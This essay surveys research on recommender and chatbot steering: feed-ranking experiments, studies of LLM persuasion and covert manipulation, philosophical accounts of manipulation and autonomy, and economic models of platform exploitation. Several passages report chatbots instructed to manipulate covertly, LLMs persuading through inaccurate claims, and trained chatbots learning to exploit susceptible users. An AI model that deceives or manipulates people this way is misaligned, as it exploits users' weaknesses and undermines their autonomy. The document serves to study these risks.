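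Unlike ordinary recommenders, the experiments with new rankings were designed to change attitudes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied the effects of a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which ones the algorithm had chosen.

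| | Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants more tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants more tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service. Yet people liked the tweets it chose only slightly more overall, and liked its political choices less. This is an example of the inversion problem in a real feed. The readers' feelings were reactions to single tweets, so they don't show a lasting change in anyone's views.

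Asking people what they want has a drawback too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by users' own ratings, the tweets shown were less angry and less partisan, mostly because the ranking left out tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

Steering can also affect how long people use a service. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users over 12 weeks. They paid some people to cut down for a while, and these people kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. They gave others an app for setting their own daily limits, which reduced social media use by about 16%. People who were using no more than they wanted would have had no reason to set limits. From these results, the researchers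 estimated that a lack of self-control accounts for 31% of social media use.

The 31% figure is less certain than the 16% because it depends on an economic model of how habits form. It also covers everything that makes the apps hard to put down, including friends' messages and boredom, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the recommender. Still, it suggests that a system rewarded for time spent on an app can gain a lot from use that people regret.

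### Persuasion by conversation

A chatbot can write its own arguments and reply to objections, so it should be able to change people's minds more easily than a recommender, which mostly chooses among things other people have made. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading LLMs with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes.

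The LLMs moved people by about 13 points, compared with a chat about a non-political topic. Members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An LLM increased the average donation by 21p, compared with about 7p for professional fundraisers.

The LLMs' advantage seems to come mainly from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an LLM to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people were bad at noticing them. Anyone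 with a transcript can see an LLM exploiting this known weakness in human reasoning.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no remaining effect on donations after four and a half months.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulation works better than ordinary persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant either discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with a chatbot that had a hidden aim, or read one-sided information cards. Some chatbots had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while others had the same aim but instructions not to deceive.

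In the conversations about policy, 30% of the chatbot's replies contained manipulative tactics when it had been told to use them, compared with 9% when it hadn't. The two versions did about equally well. Both were better than the cards at changing people's opinions and getting them to sign a petition, but not at getting them to donate money. With investments, both versions persuaded more people than the cards did to change their minds and to stake a bonus, and the manipulative one was better at strengthening views people already held. With supplements, only the manipulative version changed more people's minds than the cards did, and the non-manipulative version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

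The results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries, so findings from one population may not carry over to another. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a summary for DeepMind, that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict what people do outside them. In a single session, participants formed and revised views about funds and supplements that the researchers had invented.

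A behaviour model could provide knowledge of a particular person, so it matters whether tailoring a message to that person makes it more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues review mixed evidence on this. In one study, messages written to suit people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than general ones, but in another, personalisation added little.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

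Researchers paid people to have all these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what a company could do by secretly telling an ordinary chatbot to push a political view. They built their own service, similar to ChatGPT, and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks.

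In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Covert, over eight weeks | One open conversation |
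|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Plausible range for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade users. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. When it raised the subject, it typically wrote about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

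People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions changed no more. Using a behaviour model to predict when someone was likely to talk about money might therefore have added little to the persuasive effect, at least with such brief remarks.

The 21-to-1 comparison exaggerates the difference in lasting influence, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as much as those in Hackenburg's experiments, about 3 of the 21 points would remain after ten months. The covert effect also looked larger, at about 0.1 SD, among people who had had an opening for the subject in the last day, although they may have differed in other ways.

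Users in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. Their willingness to keep using it and their willingness to recommend it were each 0.11 SD lower. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade more forcefully to change many minds, which would make it easier to catch. But their chatbot followed a fixed instruction and couldn't learn from its failures. A company could train one to find arguments that work without arousing suspicion.

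### When a small effect matters

On a common scale, most of these effects look tiny:

| Experiment | People | Duration | Shift | Someone in the exact middle would end up above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray, new rankings | 9,386 | Up to six months | 0.027 SD | 51.1% of people |
| Velez, covert chatbot | 2,566 at the final survey | Eight weeks | 0.034 SD | 51.4% |
| Gauthier, algorithm switched on | 1,206 | Seven weeks | 0.12 SD | 54.8% |
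| Velez, open conversation | 1,406 | One conversation | 0.36 SD | 64.1% |

The outcomes differ, so the comparison is rough, but none of these treatments gave anyone control over what a typical person thinks.

A small average effect can still change what many people do. If a service with a billion users changes a decision for 0.1% of them, that is a million people. In a referendum with 10 million voters, a shift of one percentage point means 100,000 people change sides, which changes the gap between the sides by 200,000 votes. That would decide a close vote but not most others.

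Velez and colleagues compare the small covert effect they found to the effect of campaign adverts on how much voters like a candidate. Rival campaigns can each buy adverts, so their effects partly cancel out. Nobody outside X can run a competing algorithm on the same feed, so a small effect from the company's algorithm may be offset less than an equally small effect from a campaign.

An average also doesn't show who moved. A shift of one percentage point could mean that everybody became slightly more likely to say yes, or that 2% of people became 50 points more likely and nobody else changed. The second case is much more worrying, especially if those 2% are lonely, ill or very young.

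Several of the teams looked for groups that responded more strongly. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference by political views or digital literacy, and Piccardi and colleagues found none by party. But the teams could compare only groups they had thought of, using traits they had measured. A model trained on years of logs could search for susceptible people itself, as the chatbot trained on simulated therapy users did. The student-aid campaign showed that targeting has limits. Even the best rule for picking half the students lost about a quarter of the benefit, which doesn't suggest that there was a small group who would do whatever they were told.

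### What outsiders can't test

The longest of these trials lasted six months, while many people have used the same apps for over a decade. If the 0.027 SD shift repeated every six months, it would add up to 0.54 SD in ten years, but if it levelled off, it would stay at 0.027 SD. The evidence weakly suggests levelling off. Six months of new rankings had about the same effect as one week of hiding hostile posts, though the two studies changed different things and measured feelings slightly differently. Weekly surveys in the covert chatbot experiment also showed no clear growth.

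If a platform changes its ranking for everyone, politicians, journalists and video makers will start to produce whatever it promotes. Trials on separate individuals miss this change. Milli and colleagues point out that even a chronological feed contains posts written so that the algorithm will promote them, so comparing it with the algorithmic feed may understate the algorithm's effect.

More fundamentally, none of the feed experiments tried the method the strong claim describes, in which a system tries thousands of combinations of posts on millions of people and learns which ones change a belief. The researchers chose each change by hand and kept to it. Their experiments are evidence against the idea that people's opinions change easily, but they don't test the strongest form of the claim.

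Training a system to change people's beliefs is much harder than training it to increase purchases or watch time, because the system needs a measurable reward. A company can log a click within seconds, but to detect a change of mind it would usually have to survey people or rely on a substitute, such as which accounts they start to follow. If it used a substitute, the system could learn to raise that measure without changing anyone's views.

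A platform could still measure effects that outsiders can't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations (SD), a simple experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group. Detecting a shift of 0.03 SD therefore takes about 18,000 people per group, more than most of these researchers could recruit. Measuring the same people before and after reduces the number. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group of nearly two million daily users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. With another group of the same size, Twitter could have detected a change of 0.003 SD in anything it logged.

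Outside researchers depend on what the companies allow. The 2020 election studies needed Meta's staff and systems, although the agreement gave the academics the final say over the analysis and prevented Meta from blocking publication. Gauthier's team could work independently because X let users choose their feed. Piccardi and colleagues couldn't search all of X's posts, so when they added hostile posts to a participant's feed, they had to take them from other participants' feeds.

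## When steering is manipulation

The chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks had far less effect on voters than a single open argument, but many people would call only the covert influence manipulative. Manipulation seems to depend more on how an influence works than on how strong it is, so we can't tell whether a company is manipulating its customers just by measuring its effect on them.

Philosophers disagree about what can settle it. Four invented cases show where the disagreement matters. In each, a company uses a behaviour model to decide what Dana sees:

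- A music service plays a list of songs that Dana will probably enjoy.
- A shop has learned that Dana resists buying during the day but gives in when tired, so it sends a discount code at 23:40 that expires at midnight.
- A health app reminds Dana to take blood-pressure tablets, at the time and in the words that work best on similar people.
- A video service predicts that Dana is about to cancel, so it fills the top of the feed with cliffhangers until the renewal date has passed.

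### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by examining their own decision. Persuasion, which offers people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them only one sensible option, usually happen in the open. Deception is one kind of manipulation. Others work through temptation, guilt or a common bias, such as the tendency to follow the crowd.

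Behaviour logs are good at revealing weaknesses that are specific to one person or one moment. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or a "failure". Facebook said it had never used this information to target adverts. In an example from Susser and colleagues, a doctor's contact details on a health website are unlikely to manipulate anyone, but a psychiatrist's advert is manipulative if it appears only to people who seem depressed, and only at the hours when they feel worst.

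By this definition, the shop manipulates Dana because it deliberately chose an hour when Dana is tired, and Dana can't see that. The video service also manipulates Dana if Dana doesn't know why the feed has changed. The playlist doesn't, because enjoying music isn't a weakness, even though Dana can't see how the service picks the songs.

The reminder isn't manipulative if it openly makes up for forgetfulness, because it then corrects a weakness instead of exploiting it. But if the model has found that Dana responds to guilt, and the app secretly uses guilt, the reminder is manipulative even though it improves Dana's health. Susser and colleagues think such well-meant manipulation still harms people's autonomy, although a large enough benefit can justify it.

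In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects that manipulation can happen in plain sight. He imagines Zaire, a marketing expert who knows how targeted adverts work. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She recognises the tactic and tries to ignore it, but starts to doubt her decision not to have children. The adverts seem to manipulate her even though she understands them.

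Klenk also argues that if manipulation must stay hidden, whether it took place depends on how alert the victim was. Governments might then try to educate the public when they should be restraining companies. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by treating the attempt to hide an influence as the central feature of manipulation. Someone who sees through the attempt escapes it, but the culprit is still to blame, as with an attempted theft. This answer doesn't help with Zaire, because the adverts worked on her.

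### Trickery and mistakes

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes another group of philosophers who treat manipulation as trickery. In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulation is an attempt to make them fall short of those standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and people should pay most attention to what matters most for their choice. On this view, lies, distractions and guilt trips can all be manipulation, whether or not the victim notices them.

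Philosophers disagree about how to judge whether a belief or feeling is faulty. Noggle's 1996 standard was the influencer's opinion. A behaviour model has no opinion about whether Dana's guilt is excessive, and the company's staff may never have read the message it picked. Others hold that the belief or feeling must actually be faulty, which an investigator could check by looking at the message and its effect on Dana.

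The reminder passes this test because it draws Dana's attention to something that deserves it, even if the app chose its timing secretly. It would fail only if it made Dana feel worse than a missed tablet warrants. The video service's feed is less clear, because the cliffhangers may make Dana overrate a service she hardly uses, or they may remind her of what she likes about it.

The discount is a problem for the trickery view. The shop is lying if the midnight deadline is false, but if the deadline is real, Dana may have no false beliefs and buy the boots while knowing that it is unwise. Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" (2025) covers this case because it treats manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake, and it counts acting against your own better judgement (akrasia) as a mistake. Noggle introduced this partly to explain why nagging and peer pressure are manipulative, though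 critics doubt that these always work through akrasia. The discount is a better fit, because the shop deliberately picked the moment when Dana was most likely to give in.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk defines manipulation differently. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. The test is whether the manipulator would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he now prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested someone lazy rather than a clever schemer.

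Suppose the health app tests the messages "Your blood pressure was high last week" and "Don't let your family down", and chooses between them only by which gets more people to take their tablets. Because the app ignores whether a message gives people a good reason to act, it is manipulating Dana on Klenk's definition, even if the informative message wins. A music service that would play anything to keep Dana listening is also manipulative on this definition, although Dana likes every song.

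Klenk accepts that much ordinary commerce is manipulative in this sense. He treats the word as morally neutral and thinks manipulation is often permissible, as when parents steer small children. But his definition then doesn't distinguish the playlist from the midnight discount, so judging which of them is wrong requires a further theory.

### Four things to check in an AI system

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't settle on one definition. They describe four features that a definition might use:

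- Incentive: changing people would raise the system's reward during training.
- Intent: the system acts on that incentive systematically, and not just by chance.
- Covertness: people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: people would have been better off if the system had not acted that way.

Incentive, intent, covertness and harm are all hard to use as tests for manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never learn to act on it, and researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. People can be unaware of a system's decision rule, its training or its existence, and it isn't obvious which of these matters. Harm depends on what would have happened otherwise and on a judgement about which changes are good for people.

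Carroll and colleagues suggest that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. That would mean Zaire was coerced, which seems wrong, because the adverts took away none of her options.

The definitions give these answers for Dana:

| | Hidden influence | Trickery, including akrasia | Indifference | Carroll's four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
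| Playlist | No | No | Yes, if any song that kept Dana listening would do | Incentive, but little sign of harm |
| Midnight discount | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably all four |
| Tablet reminder | Only if it secretly exploits a weakness | No, unless it exaggerates | Yes, if the app cares only about results | Incentive and perhaps intent, but no clear harm |
| Feed before renewal | Yes | Only if it distorts Dana's judgement | Yes | Incentive, covertness and perhaps intent, with harm in dispute |

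All of them condemn the discount. They disagree most about the reminder, which is good for Dana but may work in a way that Dana would resent. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that no list of conditions can capture manipulation. He thinks an influence is more or less manipulative depending on features such as how far it exploits weaknesses and how openly it works. The image of operating a person like a machine ties these features together. That would explain why the discount seems a clear case of manipulation and the reminder a borderline one.

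### Nudges that adjust themselves

A nudge predictably alters people's behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or changing prices. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers. Everyone in the queue sees the same display, which stays the same until staff move it.

In *'Hypernudge'*, Yeung (2016) named a kind of nudge that uses large amounts of data to fit each person and keeps adjusting, creating a "highly personalised choice environment". The health app might start by reminding Dana at 08:00. When Dana ignores this, it tries 08:20, which works for a fortnight. When that stops working, it adds a count of how many days in a row Dana has taken the tablets. Each message is unremarkable on its own, but by adjusting them the app learns what Dana responds to.

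Susser and colleagues say Uber has used a simpler technique, reminding drivers who tried to leave the app how close they were to an earnings goal. This would become a hypernudge if the app learned which goal kept each driver on the road and changed that goal whenever it stopped working.

A hypernudge isn't necessarily manipulative, since a reminder sent at a convenient time may suit Dana well. But it is harder to notice than an ordinary nudge, because Dana's friends get different messages and Dana's own may change by next week. When a cafeteria puts the fruit in front, all the customers can see it and discuss it.

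### Is all steering manipulative?

Klenk suggests that most machines may be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because they can't understand what a reason is. Applied to a behaviour model, the argument would go like this:

1. A steering system chooses what to show Dana by its predicted effect on what Dana does.
2. Its reward counts only the action, so it would make the same choice whether that choice gave Dana a good reason or exploited a weakness.
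3. Dana can't see why the system made that choice, or what else it could have shown.
4. Influencing people covertly by whatever works, without regard to their reasons, is manipulation.
5. Therefore, steering with a behaviour model is manipulation.

The premise about predicted effects is true of any system that a company has trained to steer people, but not of a model that a bank uses only to spot fraud. Like Dana, people usually can't see what happened, though a company could explain more than most do.

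The premise about rewards is true of many systems, but it doesn't have to be. The health app's designers could let the model choose only among accurate and relevant messages. They could also reward it for results that people still approve of a month later. Klenk's doubt about machines relied partly on the claim that most of them couldn't understand cause and effect. LLMs can now explain why someone should take a tablet, so a company could build a system that gives reasons. A model that only ranks videos still works with scores and doesn't give reasons.

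The definition of manipulation in the fourth premise is the most disputed step. It is close to Klenk's view, but Susser and colleagues also require the influence to exploit a weakness, and Noggle requires it to lead to some kind of mistake. The playlist does neither, so the argument doesn't show that all steering is manipulative.

It is easier to defend the more modest claim that steering tends towards manipulation when exploiting people's weaknesses is profitable, unless the company prevents it. A system that tries many options and keeps whatever works will find those weaknesses wherever exploiting them works best, even if nobody told it to look for them. The chatbots trained on simulated users' approval did this with the few users who were susceptible.

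### Advertising, intentions and disclosure

Critics made similar complaints about advertising long before behaviour models existed. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". The philosopher Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that adverts very seldom manipulate people, and in 1997 Michael Phillips gathered evidence that critics vastly overestimate the power of advertising.

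An old practice can still be harmful, and Susser and colleagues argue that digital targeting makes this one worse. A billboard shows everyone the same message all day, while a shop with Dana's log can choose which message to send to Dana's phone, and at what minute. They quote the philosopher Joel Rudinow, who observed in 1978 that people try hard to hide their weaknesses, so few manipulators know enough about enough people to exploit them. Behaviour logs make that ignorance much less of an obstacle. Phillips's warning still has some force, though, because most experiments with feeds did little to change people's views.

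A company might also say that it can't avoid influencing people, because some video has to come first in the feed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded train. A passenger can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job off the train just before the doors close.

Another objection is that a model can't manipulate anyone because it has no intentions. Often a person supplies the intention, such as a manager who decides to send discounts when customers are tired. The harder case is a system whose designers asked only for more sales, and which learns by itself to send the discounts at midnight. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it, which might describe the designers.

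Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in a sense that does not require a mind, and they stress that designers remain responsible for what their systems do. One test they discuss is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Suppose Dana starts going to bed early, so midnight discounts stop working. If the system then learns to send them at the end of Dana's commute, when Dana is also tired, it is systematically timing discounts to Dana's tiredness. A single midnight discount sent while the system was trying out times at random would be an accident.

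If manipulation has to be hidden, the shop might avoid it by adding a disclosure to its email: "We sent this now because you tend to buy when you're tired." Susser and colleagues doubt that notices are enough. People would need to understand who is influencing them, how and why, but a short notice leaves out too much and a full one overwhelms them. Zaire understood all three, and the adverts still affected her. A fair test of disclosure is whether it stops people's beliefs or choices from shifting. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies this test to an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics during a conversation.

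### Products that look better than they are

In an economic model of manipulation, by contrast, understanding what a platform knows can fully protect its customers. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to examine when a platform's knowledge about its customers helps them and when it hurts them.

In the model, a platform offers a customer one product at a time. Each product is good or bad, and the customer learns which by using it. A good product never disappoints, while an ordinary bad one eventually does. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something hides their faults for a while. Examples include games with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins. In *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Makhdoumi also mentions impulse buying and says that platforms can predict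 the forces behind it.

The longer a product goes without disappointing, the more the customer trusts it. If μ is the customer's estimate of the chance that it is good, then until bad news arrives μ rises at the rate

μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)γ.

Here γ is the rate at which an ordinary bad product disappoints the customer, and λ is the customer's current estimate of the chance that the product is glossy if it is bad. A month without disappointment reassures the customer less when λ is high, because gloss might be hiding the faults. The platform charges as much as the customer will pay, so the price rises with μ.

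Customers know that glossy products exist, but they don't know that the platform has learned from similar customers which ones they are. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if customers knew this, they could treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could not use its knowledge against them.

A simplified example shows why the platform might push a bad product. Suppose a good game is worth £12 a month to Dana and a bad one is worth nothing. Half of all games are good, a quarter are bad and ordinary, and a quarter are bad and glossy. Ordinary bad games disappoint after one month. Dana knows these proportions, so she will pay £6 for the first month of any game. If the gloss on bad games lasts longer than a month, a game that hasn't disappointed her by then has a 0.5 / 0.75, or two-thirds, chance of being good, and she will pay £8 for the next month.

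The platform has two games. It knows that game B is glossy, and therefore bad. Game A isn't glossy, so it has a two-thirds chance of being good. The platform can start with either game and switch if it disappoints. Over three months, the average results are:

| | Gloss lasts throughout | Gloss wears off within a month |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's income if it starts with A | £21.33 | £24 |
| Platform's income if it starts with B | £22 | £20 |
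| Dana's gain if it starts with A | £2.67 | £0 |
| Dana's gain if it starts with B | −£22 | −£4 |

In the last column every bad game disappoints within a month, so Dana will pay the full £12 for one that doesn't.

When the gloss lasts, the platform earns 67p more with B than with A. It knows that B is worthless, but also that B won't disappoint Dana, while A might. Dana loses £22 instead of gaining £2.67. When the gloss wears off quickly, B soon disappoints her, so the platform prefers to start with A.

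Acemoglu and colleagues prove this more generally. If gloss wears off quickly enough, the platform's knowledge benefits both the platform and its customers. If gloss wears off slowly enough, the platform still benefits, but customers lose more than the platform gains. The theorems don't cover the rates in between.

### Why more choice can make it worse

Having more products to choose from normally helps customers find a good one, but it also gives the platform more chances to find a glossy one. If gloss lasts and all the products look about equally promising at the start, the platform will push a glossy product whenever it has one.

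With the same proportions as before, each game has a 0.75 chance of not being glossy. Suppose gloss never wears off. Dana then ends up with a good game only if none of the platform's n games is glossy and at least one is good. The probability of this is 0.75ⁿ − 0.25ⁿ. If the platform can't recognise gloss, Dana keeps the first game that doesn't disappoint.

| Games on the platform | Chance that at least one is glossy | Dana ends up with a good game if the platform can't recognise gloss | Dana ends up with a good game if it can |
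|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 76% | 67% | 24% |
| 10 | 94% | 67% | 6% |

A wider choice of products hurts Dana if the platform is well informed, though it would help if the platform were ignorant. Acemoglu and colleagues call the combination of better data and more products a "double whammy". Their proof assumes that gloss lasts a long time, that Dana's initial beliefs about the products are similar, and that there are enough products to begin with. If Dana strongly favoured one game from the start, the platform might earn more by offering that game.

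The model shows how customers could lose but contains no data on how often they do. It has only one platform, so Dana can't switch to a rival, and she never works out what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether manipulation would continue once people got used to it. Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of the research, says it is unclear whether competition would reduce manipulation or whether warning people would change their behaviour.

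Even so, how quickly people discover a bad choice helps to distinguish Dana's four cases. Listeners can tell within three minutes that a song is dull, so a music service has little to gain from pushing one. By morning Dana is no longer tired, but realising then that the boots were a mistake helps only if the shop accepts returns. The cost of a subscription can go unnoticed for much longer. An earlier version of the research, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), gives credit cards and subscription programmes with delayed costs as examples of what websites might push. Dana could pay for the video service for months before noticing that the cliffhangers were the only reason to stay.

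## What steering does to autonomy, welfare and power

A company could redesign its system until nobody would call it manipulative and still leave Dana worse off. She might have less say over her own life, her life might go less well, or she might live in a society where a few firms have too much influence over everybody. Any of these can happen without the others.

### Two ideas of autonomy

Autonomy is self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that autonomous people act on desires and values that are in some sense their own. It is hard to say what makes a desire someone's own.

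Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, looked for the answer in how people regard their desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he is moved by "a force other than his own" (quoted in Pomona College's notes on the article). On this account, Dana watches a fourth episode at midnight autonomously only if she is content to act on her desire to watch it.

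Critics ask where that contentment comes from. If advertising produced it, it seems no more Dana's own than the craving. Checking it against a still higher desire raises the same question about that desire. John Christman proposed looking at a desire's history. Roughly, a desire is Dana's own if she wouldn't reject how she came to have it once she knew.

Joseph Raz's conditions for autonomy also cover a person's surroundings. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list them as suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means that nobody else controls the person's choices by coercion or manipulation. Raz imagined two people who lack an adequate range of options. A man stuck in a pit has enough food to live on but can choose only when to eat, sleep or scratch. A wild animal hunts a woman on a desert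 island day and night, so all her choices are about survival. Neither can lead a life of their own, even if they know exactly what they want.

Steering can satisfy one of these accounts and fail the other:

| Invented case | Does Dana endorse the desire she acts on? | Does she have adequate options, free of another's control? |
|---|---|---|
| A job site predicts that Dana will take a local office job, so it hides everything else. She takes one and is glad. | Yes | No |
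| A bakery openly sends Dana a photo of a cake every afternoon. She buys one and wishes she hadn't wanted it. | No | Yes, since she can block the bakery or eat something else |

Wall would be less lenient with the bakery. In *Autonomy and Options*, he argues that an extra option can make a set of options worse for someone's autonomy if it is enticing enough to pull them away from their plans, as the Sirens' song did to sailors. But people also need some exposure to temptation, because it is partly how they discover they want to live differently. A service that removed every temptation from Dana's day would protect her current plans but make it harder for her to find better ones.

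### The perfect offer

Suppose a service can always correctly work out what Dana would choose if she had all the facts and a month to think. It then offers her only that one flat, one job or one film. What has she lost?

Dana hasn't lost any satisfaction, and she has saved many months. On a simple reading of Frankfurt's account, she hasn't lost any autonomy either, because she endorses everything she does. Frankfurt (1969) had earlier argued in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* that people can be responsible for what they do even when they had no alternative, provided that the lack of an alternative isn't why they did it. As Greenspan explains, the person in each of his examples decides for "reasons of his own", while something in the background would have produced the same act anyway. Dana might likewise take the job because she likes it, and seeing the hidden list of ninety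 other jobs wouldn't have changed her choice.

But being responsible for one act is narrower than running one's own life, and the people in Frankfurt's examples still make up their own minds, which Dana doesn't need to do. Frankfurt thought that a person could feel unfree on realising that the match between his will and his deeper wishes was "not his own doing". Wall, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, describes someone who always gets what they would have chosen but has no control over whether they get it. Dana would notice her lack of control on the day the company changed what the service was for, because she would have no other offers to turn to and little practice in finding them.

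There may also be no right answer for the service to find. Imagine 1,000 people in Dana's position, of whom 520 would choose nursing after a month's thought and 480 carpentry. If the service can't tell them apart and offers each person the likelier career, it will send all of them into nursing. More data might separate the two groups. But the two careers may also be good in ways that can't be measured against each other, so neither is right for Dana until she picks it. Wall adopts the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that people express their individuality in settling such choices. Dana's month of thinking would then produce the answer, and a service that skipped it would be choosing for her.

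This matters little when the choice is tonight's film. People happily let a friend order for them in a restaurant. When Dana can see the full catalogue with one tap, the perfect offer is just a very good recommendation. But if she can't see the alternatives, and the offers cover homes, jobs and friends, her situation is closer to that of the man in the pit, though more comfortable.

Suppose the service had spent the previous year filling Dana's feed with pleasant videos of a suburb where its business partner is building flats. After a month's thought, she would now choose one of those flats, so the offer is still perfect, and she still endorses it. Frankfurt's account has trouble explaining what went wrong, but Christman's can explain it if learning about the videos would make Dana disown her wish for the flat.

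The philosopher Enoch points out that oppressed people sometimes consent to their oppression, and that their consent may only show how deep the oppression goes. Dana isn't oppressed, but her agreement is similarly weak evidence that the service treated her well, because the service helped to produce her agreement.

Parents, friends and teachers also shape what people want. If a teacher got Dana to love music, that influence would probably pass Christman's test, since Dana would be grateful if she looked back on how it happened. But the test relies on Dana's present judgement, and a service that can shape her wishes might also shape what she thinks of being shaped. If it did so thoroughly enough, its influence would pass too. Raz's condition of independence helps because an outsider can check who controlled the process, and for what purpose, without relying on Dana's feelings about it.

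Wall doubts that interference by other people is much worse for autonomy than bad luck. Suppose a stranger tells you that your car will be damaged if you park in a certain spot. Whether this is a threat or a friendly warning about building work overhead, you lose the parking space. Wall thinks a wrongful threat does some extra harm, which is large if it comes from a spouse or an employer and very small if it comes from someone distant. Even if a video service seems distant in this sense, its steering system can adapt to whatever Dana does to avoid it, whereas you can avoid the building work by parking elsewhere.

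### Two selves and one log

A company's data may not show whether Dana is better off, even if we set autonomy aside. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, uses a model to show why.

In the model, two selves share one user. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item it still wants, and gives up W, the value of whatever else Dana could be doing. After each item it remains interested with probability q. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, an item hooks it, and Dana goes on to the next one without asking herself whether she wants to. Once the reflective self has had enough, the session continues until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The average number of items in a session is

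T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the session's average net value to the reflective self is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items Dana wanted, and the second covers those she watched because she couldn't stop. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if S is at least zero. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results are:

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Dana's welfare |
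|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As compulsive as Dana will accept | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more compulsive still | 0.8 | 0.84 | She stops visiting | 0 |
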